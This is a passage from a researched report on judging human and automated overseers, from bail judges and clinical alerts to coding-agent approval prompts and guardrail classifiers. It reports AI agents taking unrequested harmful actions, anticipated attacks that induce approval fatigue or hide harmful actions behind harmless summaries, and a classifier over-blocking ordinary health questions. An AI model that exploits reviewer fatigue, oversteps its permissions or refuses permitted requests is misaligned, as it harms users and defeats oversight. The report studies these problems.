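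Assignment is often random only within groups. The US Patent Office first sorts applications by technology, and the choice of examiner is then effectively random among specialists in that field. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a guide to research that relies on such assignment, therefore compares examiners with others who could have received the same application. A company that sends its hardest cases to senior reviewers would have to make the same adjustment. The problem is easier to avoid with software monitors, since a developer can run several on identical outputs.

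Someone also has to find the misses. Illness brings some undiagnosed patients back to hospital, but a faulty AI output that gets through may never attract attention again. Reviewers who sample the passed outputs must look equally hard at every overseer's. More thorough follow-up of one overseer would make that overseer appear to miss more. (Research on judges who override risk scores has a related difficulty, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released.)

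Misses are usually few, so two overseers' counts can differ by chance. Overseer A had 20 misses and Overseer B had 30, a gap that chance could easily produce. With ten times as many cases and the same rates, the counts would be 200 and 300, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Even a clear result doesn't explain why an overseer discriminates poorly. Chan and colleagues note that what they call skill may include effort, or the quality of the information a radiologist's team passes on. A careful overseer with a wrong rule would also fail the test, since it would flag outputs that are sound according to the reference judgement and pass some that are faulty. If the reference judgement is wrong instead, an overseer with the right rule can look inaccurate.

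## When people override algorithms in hiring and bail

Employers and courts often show a person an algorithm's recommendation and leave the decision to that person, who acts as the algorithm's overseer. Someone who frequently overrides the algorithm may have relevant information that it lacks, such as how an applicant came across in an interview, or may be mistaken. Hiring and bail decisions offer a way to find out which, because some outcomes become known later, such as whether a new employee quits or a released defendant appears in court.

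### What each explanation predicts

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, put both explanations into one model. A manager values a job applicant at

(1 − k) × a + k × b

where a is the applicant's worth to the firm, b is anything else that appeals to the manager, and k, between 0 and 1, is the weight the manager puts on b. A shared hobby could count towards b, and so could a false impression from an interview. The manager can't observe a directly, but has a test score and a private impression that may be more or less accurate.

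In this model, managers override the test more often when their private impressions are more accurate, and also when k is larger. Telling these causes apart requires looking at the quality of the hires as well as the number of overrides. A manager with k = 0 overrides only when private information outweighs the test, so if every manager had k = 0, those who overrode more would make better hires. If managers who override more make worse hires, some of them must be biased or mistaken.

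People also override algorithms because they prefer a different threshold. A judge may agree with an algorithm about which defendants are riskier and still want to release more of them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, point out that such a judge would do exactly as well as the algorithm if both released the same share of defendants. In that comparison, a judge with useful extra knowledge would do better than the algorithm, and a mistaken judge would do worse.

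### Hiring against a test

Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job, but compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests or working in a call centre. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred. The data cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers after the firms introduced this test.

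The main outcome was how long people stayed in the job. Half of those whose employment had ended left within 99 days, even though the first several weeks were paid training. As the test spread from one location to another, it increased new hires' time in the job by about 25% over what would be expected under the firms' earlier practices.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The manager has hired the yellow over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows over all three greens would have made six, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. Dividing by the maximum adjusts for the number of exceptions possible in each group of applicants. The average rate was 22%.

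Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. The test was useful, and locations where managers made more exceptions gained less from it. An employer who saw only how often managers departed from the test might have concluded that it was poor.

Some applicants whom a manager had passed over were later hired by the same firm, which allowed a more direct comparison with the people chosen ahead of them. If the exceptions had been well informed, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Managers might have accepted shorter stays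 in return for faster workers, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour at the six firms that supplied those figures.

The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow applicant, the hire looks like an exception. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to happen. The result may not hold for other kinds of work. These employees worked alone on simple tasks, and the managers who chose them generally didn't supervise them afterwards, so the managers had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect private judgement to be more valuable for complex jobs.

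### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. It recommended detention for those with the highest risk of a new arrest. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so their decisions could be measured against a single goal. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

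To compare a judge with the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as the judge did, starting with the lowest risk scores. But the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. If we assume only the best or the worst about all of them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

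Angelova and colleagues solved this problem by using the fact that judges differ in leniency. As with the radiologists and their chest X-rays, which judge heard a case was effectively random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. The method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants with risk scores below a certain cut-off.
2. For each judge, plot the misconduct rate of those released against the share released.
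3. Fit a straight line through the judges and extend it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. Its height there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off had gone free.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5% of defendants, and the method estimates that 13.8% of that group would have committed misconduct if all of them had been released. If a judge released the same share of defendants but 17% of those released committed misconduct, the judge's choices would have raised the misconduct rate by 3.2 percentage points.

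On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The misconduct rate among the people they released was 15.9%. If they had chosen whom to release at random, the expected rate would have been 14.7%, the estimated average for all defendants. Releasing everyone would thus have lowered the misconduct rate but raised the number of incidents from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants.

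The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is fairly robust. The share ranges from 74% to 98% under other definitions of misconduct, other ways of drawing the line, and separate calculations for different groups of defendants. The comparison with a lottery is much less robust. The share of judges who did worse than the lottery falls to 41% if the calculation ignores when each case was heard, and to 20% if only missed court dates count as misconduct.

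### Good and bad judges overrode equally often

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked similar on the information the algorithm used. Override rate explained only about 1% of the variation in which group a judge belonged to. With only 62 judges and noisy estimates for each, a moderate relationship is still possible, but the override rate would have been a poor guide to which judges to trust.

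The results of the judges' decisions were more informative. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that judges who performed better in the first half tended to perform better in the second (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for noise). Experience did not predict performance. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better-performing group, though the study's explanations for this are tentative.

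The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of their risk. Also, after these judges heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such drop, although the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

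### Why both studies can be right

In both studies, overrides tended to make outcomes worse. They differ on whether frequent overriders did worse than infrequent ones, which depends on why some people override more than others. Suppose four people each receive 100 recommendations:

| | Overrides | Improved the outcome | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Manager B | 30 | 8 | 22 |
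| Judge C | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Judge D | 18 | 6 | 12 |

Manager B's extra overrides are mostly mistakes, so B's higher count is correctly read as a sign of the worse overseer. The judges differ just as clearly in quality, but their counts are identical. If the managers' extra overrides had come from good information, the count would have made the better manager look worse.

The two studies also counted different things. Hoffman and colleagues fixed the number of hires when they calculated the exception rate, so it measures only how far a manager reordered the applicants. The judges' override rate also reflects what share of defendants they wanted to release, which ranged from just above 70% to more than 95%. The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5%, so a judge who released 95% had to override at least a tenth of all recommendations, even if they agreed with every risk score. Such overrides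 reveal a judge's threshold but don't measure their skill, so they make the total less informative.

### When the staff were right

In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. It gave each report a score from 1 to 20 and marked the riskiest for mandatory investigation, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed wrong information into the algorithm, often by recording past events as zero. Many displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

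De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff declined to investigate 34% of the reports labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that got the label only because of the fault. The contrast was greater when the displayed score was too low. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest.

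A recalculated score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that staff were right. The results of the investigations are better evidence. Social workers visited families in the same range of displayed scores and accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others. Here the overrides pointed to a fault in the algorithm, and always following the displayed score would have left some high-risk families without a visit.

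Staff may have succeeded partly because they had information the fault hadn't affected. They could hear what the caller said and look up the correct records in the county's own system. They had also learned to do the job before the algorithm arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people who had always worked with the scores would have done as well. Even with these advantages, staff still investigated 57% of the reports wrongly labelled mandatory.

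Bail algorithms don't always beat judges either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A widely used risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, generated a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only about half, chosen at random. The judge went against about 24% of the recommendations they saw. Seeing the recommendations did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. Following them automatically would have made the decisions worse, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

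This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of Angelova and colleagues, who compared judges and the algorithm at equal release rates. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without seeing the algorithm's advice, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% and the judge required it in 25%. A judge who was no better than the algorithm at identifying risky defendants could still have made fewer mistakes by being less strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues also did not find that the judge was reliably right when overriding the algorithm.

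### From risk scores to current AI

Most of this evidence concerns simple statistical scores. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on algorithms that predict risk in criminal cases and found only one system in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They conclude that judges often override risk scores, but that there is little evidence about when this improves decisions.

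A better algorithm leaves a person fewer errors to correct. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's scoring system with a machine-learning model, misconduct fell by another 0.4 percentage points and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. The gain was small because both systems used the same short list of facts about a defendant's age, charges and record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that machine learning helps most with richer material such as text, images or sound. A current language model that could read a whole case file might therefore use some of the information that gave the best judges their advantage.

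*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this possibility mathematically. It assumes that people treat an AI system's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence, so they may count that evidence twice. If a person and an AI system have mostly different information, even an imperfect decision-maker benefits from the advice, and the two together can outperform either alone. But as the AI system improves, letting it decide alone eventually becomes better. So an override is most likely to help when the person has seen something the AI system has not, as the staff in Allegheny County had.

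In 2024, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model on the Dane County cases and found that it classified defendants less accurately than the judge. Models have improved greatly since then. The judge never saw the model's advice, so the test doesn't measure how well people override a language model.

How often people override a system also depends on how it presents its output. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40% in borderline cases. The recommendations evidently changed some judges' decisions, so a low override rate can reflect deference as well as agreement. A company that replaces a score with an explicit recommendation may therefore see fewer overrides even if accuracy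 does not improve.

Developers may also want to train AI systems on overrides. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that when a clinician rejects an AI system's recommendation, the treatment the clinician chooses instead is a valuable expert preference that the system can learn from. The paper reports no measured benefit to patients, and the bail study gives reason for caution. Angelova and colleagues trained models to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the original algorithm's inputs. The models did slightly worse than that algorithm, even when they imitated the better judges, whose advantage came from information the models did not have.

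## How alerts and approval prompts wear out human reviewers

The bail judges had one recommendation to consider in each case, whereas doctors and software developers may face dozens of warnings or requests a day, most of which need no action. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year.

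The common explanation for alert fatigue is that people learn that dismissing alerts is safe. Most alerts are false or trivial, so dismissing them is usually right and nothing bad follows. After enough repetition, people dismiss alerts without really reading them. When an alert that matters appears, it looks like the others, and they dismiss it too.

A doctor with this habit overrides many warnings, while a developer with it rejects very few of a coding agent's requests.

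### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Ancker and colleagues used three and a half years of data on 112 primary-care clinicians to test two explanations for why people stop responding to alerts. One is overload, in which people receive too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to a particular alert as they get used to it.

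The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. For every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, they were 10% less likely to accept one. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference. Of the six reminders introduced during the study, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, probably because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

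Desensitisation may still happen with other alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate at which doctors responded to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted the first warning. Clinicians may have overridden the repeats by reflex, or because their original reason still applied. A doctor with a good reason to ignore a warning about a patient in March probably still has that reason in June. The researchers had far too many alerts to check whether each override was justified, so they couldn't tell how many were due to habit.

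### How often doctors override medication alerts

Other researchers have checked whether individual overrides were appropriate, and their results vary widely. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of warnings that two drugs may interact badly. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings on average, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Doctors at a hospital with an 80% override rate could therefore be nearly always right to dismiss the warnings, or nearly always wrong.

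*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar spread across 23 studies of several kinds of medication alert. Override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses typically made this judgment by reading the patient's chart and comparing the prescription with published guidelines. Agreement among reviewers was high in the studies that reported it.

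One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescriptions. Clinicians overrode four kinds of alert at roughly similar rates, but with very different justification:

| What the alert concerned | Override rate | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% |

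A hospital could probably drop or rewrite many of the allergy alerts, but the clinicians were usually wrong to dismiss the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would treat both kinds of alert alike.

Another study of kidney alerts, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found similar results. Prescribers overrode 78% of the alerts, and only 29% of the 289 overrides the researchers examined were appropriate. The 40 prescribers who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode about 90% of them, compared with an average of 70% for everyone else. This difference is consistent with fatigue, but those 40 prescribers may also have had more patients whose kidney problems they already knew about.

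The most extreme figures come from allergy alerts. In the dataset described in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in 2023. The average patient had set off 11 alerts. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of the alerts that warned of a life-threatening reaction, which suggests that the recorded severity hardly influenced them. But a doctor should override even a life-threatening alert if the patient's record lists the allergy by mistake or the patient has since taken the drug safely.

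Inappropriate overrides harm patients. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for injuries caused by drugs, and all five reported that inappropriate overrides led to more of them. Doctors can still benefit from the few alerts they act on, even if they dismiss most of them. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of evidence on patient safety, concludes that computerised prescribing with this kind of support reduces medication errors, although the evidence that it prevents injuries is weaker.

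### Scoring the alert and the response separately

In 2012, McCoy and colleagues published a framework for judging whether each alert was appropriate for the patient and whether the doctor responded appropriately. An override counts against the alert if the alert was wrong, and against the doctor if the alert was right and the doctor should have acted on it.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) used this framework in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts. They couldn't assess the doctor's response in six cases, and the other 376 fell into four groups:

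| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | 13 successful alerts | 15 wrongly dismissed alerts |
| Inappropriate alert | 340 justified overrides | 8 cases in which the doctor followed a bad alert |

The doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts, or 93%. They were right in 340 of those cases, because the software raised far too many inappropriate alerts. The other 15 overrides were mistakes. That is a small share of all overrides, but only 28 alerts were appropriate, so the doctors dismissed more than half of them.

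The doctors' responses evidently weren't completely automatic, since they acted on 46% of the appropriate alerts but only about 2% of the inappropriate ones. Still, a doctor who dismissed all 382 alerts unread would have responded appropriately in at least 348 cases, or 91%. The real doctors did so in 353, or 92%. When reading alerts makes so little difference, people can easily slip into ignoring them.

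These proportions probably don't hold for the whole hospital. Park and colleagues deliberately chose 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, and left out warnings about interactions between drugs. The reviewers also agreed only modestly about which responses were appropriate.

McCoy and colleagues had earlier tested the framework on 487 alerts about patients with acute kidney injury and got a very different result. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* reports that reviewers found only 17% of the doctors' responses inappropriate, although they considered 80% of the alerts appropriate and doctors at first overrode 82% of them. Within 24 hours, the doctors had changed or stopped 47% of the drugs concerned.

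Doctors often responded reasonably even when they overrode an appropriate alert. Of the 487 alerts, 96 were inappropriate and doctors overrode 400, so they must have overridden at least 304 appropriate ones. Only 82 responses were inappropriate, so in at least 222 cases a doctor overrode an appropriate alert and still responded appropriately. Many of these doctors may have just postponed the change.

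The computer log in Seoul had the opposite problem. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted because doctors had changed or withdrawn the order. But the medical records showed that in most of these cases a doctor had issued the same prescription again within 48 hours, which Park and colleagues counted as an override. A log can therefore exaggerate or greatly understate how often doctors reject advice, depending on how long it tracks each prescription.

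Some alerts are so badly designed that more attentive doctors wouldn't help. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medications. It can appear before the pharmacist has finished an earlier step, when the doctor can't yet verify them. Another appears by mistake when an outpatient clinician opens a hospital inpatient's record. Overrides of these alerts are useful evidence for whoever maintains the software.

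### What counts as alert fatigue

Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign of alert fatigue, but very few define the term. For *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a definition that could be used to tell whether fatigue was present, and that definition used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

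Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue should affect every type of alert. If people override all types at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible cause, but if they mostly mishandle one type, they may have misunderstood it or underestimated its importance. Ray and colleagues point to the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, in which interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Making the severity of those warnings clearer might work better than showing fewer of them, which could remove some that doctors needed.

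Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a statistically significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an established baseline and after allowing for other causes. This improves on counting overrides because someone must check whether each response was right. Requiring the fall to last also separates fatigue from a brief drop in performance. Nobody has tested the measure yet, and they present it as a hypothesis.

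It could miss the fatigue that matters most if it combines responses to good and bad alerts. Suppose a doctor receives 100 alerts a month, of which 10 are appropriate:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alerts acted on | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Inappropriate alerts dismissed | 85 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Override rate | 87% | 95% |
| Appropriate responses overall | 93% | 91% |

The doctor has gone from missing two important alerts a month to missing seven, but the overall rate of appropriate responses has fallen by only two percentage points. Calculating the rate separately for appropriate alerts would reveal the decline immediately, but these alerts may be scarce, and Park and colleagues had only 28.

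Another problem is that the acceptance rate may start too low to fall. In the data that Ancker and colleagues analysed, the median clinician accepted 0.0% of drug warnings from the start. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on the alerts. Their response rate might be very low and stable. Whether this is fatigue or distrust is partly a matter of definition, but either way the staff would miss a useful alert among the useless ones.

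Response rates also depend on how easily people can dismiss an alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital gave the more serious problems stronger alerts, which accounts for some of the difference. But a hospital that turned its warnings into reminders would probably see many more overrides even if its staff were no more tired.

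### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents put developers in a similar position. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because an attentive reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were harmless and what the user wanted. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many people approve by reflex.

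Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so general passivity can't explain why they approve 97% of its commands. But the two rates aren't directly comparable. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user had in mind, and rejecting it may be a way to ask for changes. Users who were equally careful with both would still reject more plans than commands.

Surveys provide more direct evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same, so careful code reviewers were not reliably more careful about commands. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a careful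 review afterwards may not reveal the damage.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who weren't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, though the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. The participants volunteered and reported their own behavior, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general.

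*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run, and a developer would learn little more by reading the prompt carefully.

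Many people respond to constant prompts by switching them off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nobody was asked to approve what the agent did in those sessions, so the 97% approval rate excludes it.

A low rejection rate can be misread as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If a company gave an agent wider permissions because its users had approved the last 500 requests, the agent might be gaining those permissions because the requests had worn the users out. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*,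 researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic used a dangerous command that its research vendor planted in each of the 1,053 paid testers' sessions. The testers knew they were being evaluated. The vendor changed only the text of the prompt, so the dangerous command never ran.

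Testers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed level.

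Nobody could have learned this from the approval log alone. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a user rejects 3% of all prompts. If the user catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, those catches contribute about 0.01 percentage points to the rejection rate. If the user caught 89% instead, more than six times as many, they would contribute about 0.09 points. The overall rate would rise from 3% to less than 3.1%, which is too small a change for anyone to notice.

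A very low correction rate can therefore mean that the agent is reliable or that the overseer has stopped looking, and it is almost impossible to tell which when dangerous actions are rare. The planted command made it possible to tell because everyone knew in advance that the right answer was to refuse.

The exact figures warrant caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and a developer with access to a company's live database might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result doesn't show whether a few people were consistently vigilant or everyone sometimes caught dangerous commands by chance.

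The fall from 17% to 5% fits fatigue, but the testers who saw the dangerous prompt late may instead have been less careful from the beginning. People who approve prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so this could happen if the vendor didn't randomly decide how many prompts came before the dangerous one. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it.

Records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users had real work at stake, but they chose which mode to use and may have used the two modes for different tasks. The software developer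 Simon Willison, writing the day after Anthropic published its results, found it easy to believe that people get tired of confirming actions. But he noted that the automated check had still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

An independent experiment in quite different conditions found people to be much better reviewers. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

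Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 decisions to make, and the prompts described each action in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. More than a third of the actions were ones to refuse, so people were often reminded that refusing was sometimes right. Some approvals may not have been lapses. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome.

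Yan tested two ways of showing users fewer prompts, and neither made them better at blocking unrequested actions. This suggests that the number of prompts is not the whole problem. In one group, an AI model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left the user to decide on the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. These users blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw every prompt. In the other group, users set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time. They received about 11 prompts on average and blocked roughly 40% of the unrequested actions.

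The second result is less certain, because Yan recruited extra people for that group after the initial random assignment. A session of 18 actions is also too short to tire people as much as a full working day would. But within that session, people who saw fewer prompts did not look more carefully at the remaining ones.

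## Guardrail classifiers that block harmless requests

A guardrail classifier can block many harmless requests if its rules are too broad or its threshold is too low, even though it doesn't tire as a human reviewer does. Anthropic changed the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 several times in 2026 and explained most of the changes, so the case shows fairly clearly how much an overseer can contribute to a block rate.

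### From written rules to a blocked request

Anthropic starts with a written set of rules, which it calls the classifier's constitution, that separates restricted content from permitted content. It produces training examples from those rules and trains a small AI model on them. Such a classifier typically scores how likely each request is to be restricted, and the system intervenes when the score passes a threshold.

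For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published the rules for Fable 5, which sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by attacking them | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
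| Benign use | Debugging, or installing security updates | Allow |

"Dual use" means that the same work can serve attackers and defenders. The low-risk category largely overlaps with Anthropic's safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Some benign requests also fall inside the margin, and Anthropic counts those blocks as false positives.

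Fable 5.1, the version released in September, screens for cyberattacks in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). First, a probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to identify traffic related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines that traffic, and the system combines its output with the probe's to decide whether to block. The training data gave extra weight to long tasks that an agent carries out alone, because these would make widespread misuse possible.

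According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company's own apps notify users of the fallback, and the less capable model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Companies that connect to Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal instead, unless they have set up a fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

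### A wide margin at launch

When Fable 5 came out on June 9, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback.

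Common medical questions triggered the fallback far more often than that average suggests. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, typed 500 common health searches into Fable 5 during its first four days. The classifier diverted 243 of them, or 48.6%, and another 21 answers broke off partway through. The 48.6% rate is compatible with the average, because if one session in twenty had consisted of a single question like these, those sessions would have added only about 2.4 percentage points to the overall fallback rate.

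The classifier diverted 32 of 36 questions about cancer, but only one of 55 about how to diagnose or treat something. It diverted nearly all questions containing the word "cured". It also diverted "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but let through the same question about high blood pressure. A low threshold doesn't fully explain this difference, because the two questions are about equally harmless and equally biological. Their scores may have fallen just on either side of the threshold, but a classifier that separates such similar questions is probably reacting to something other than danger.

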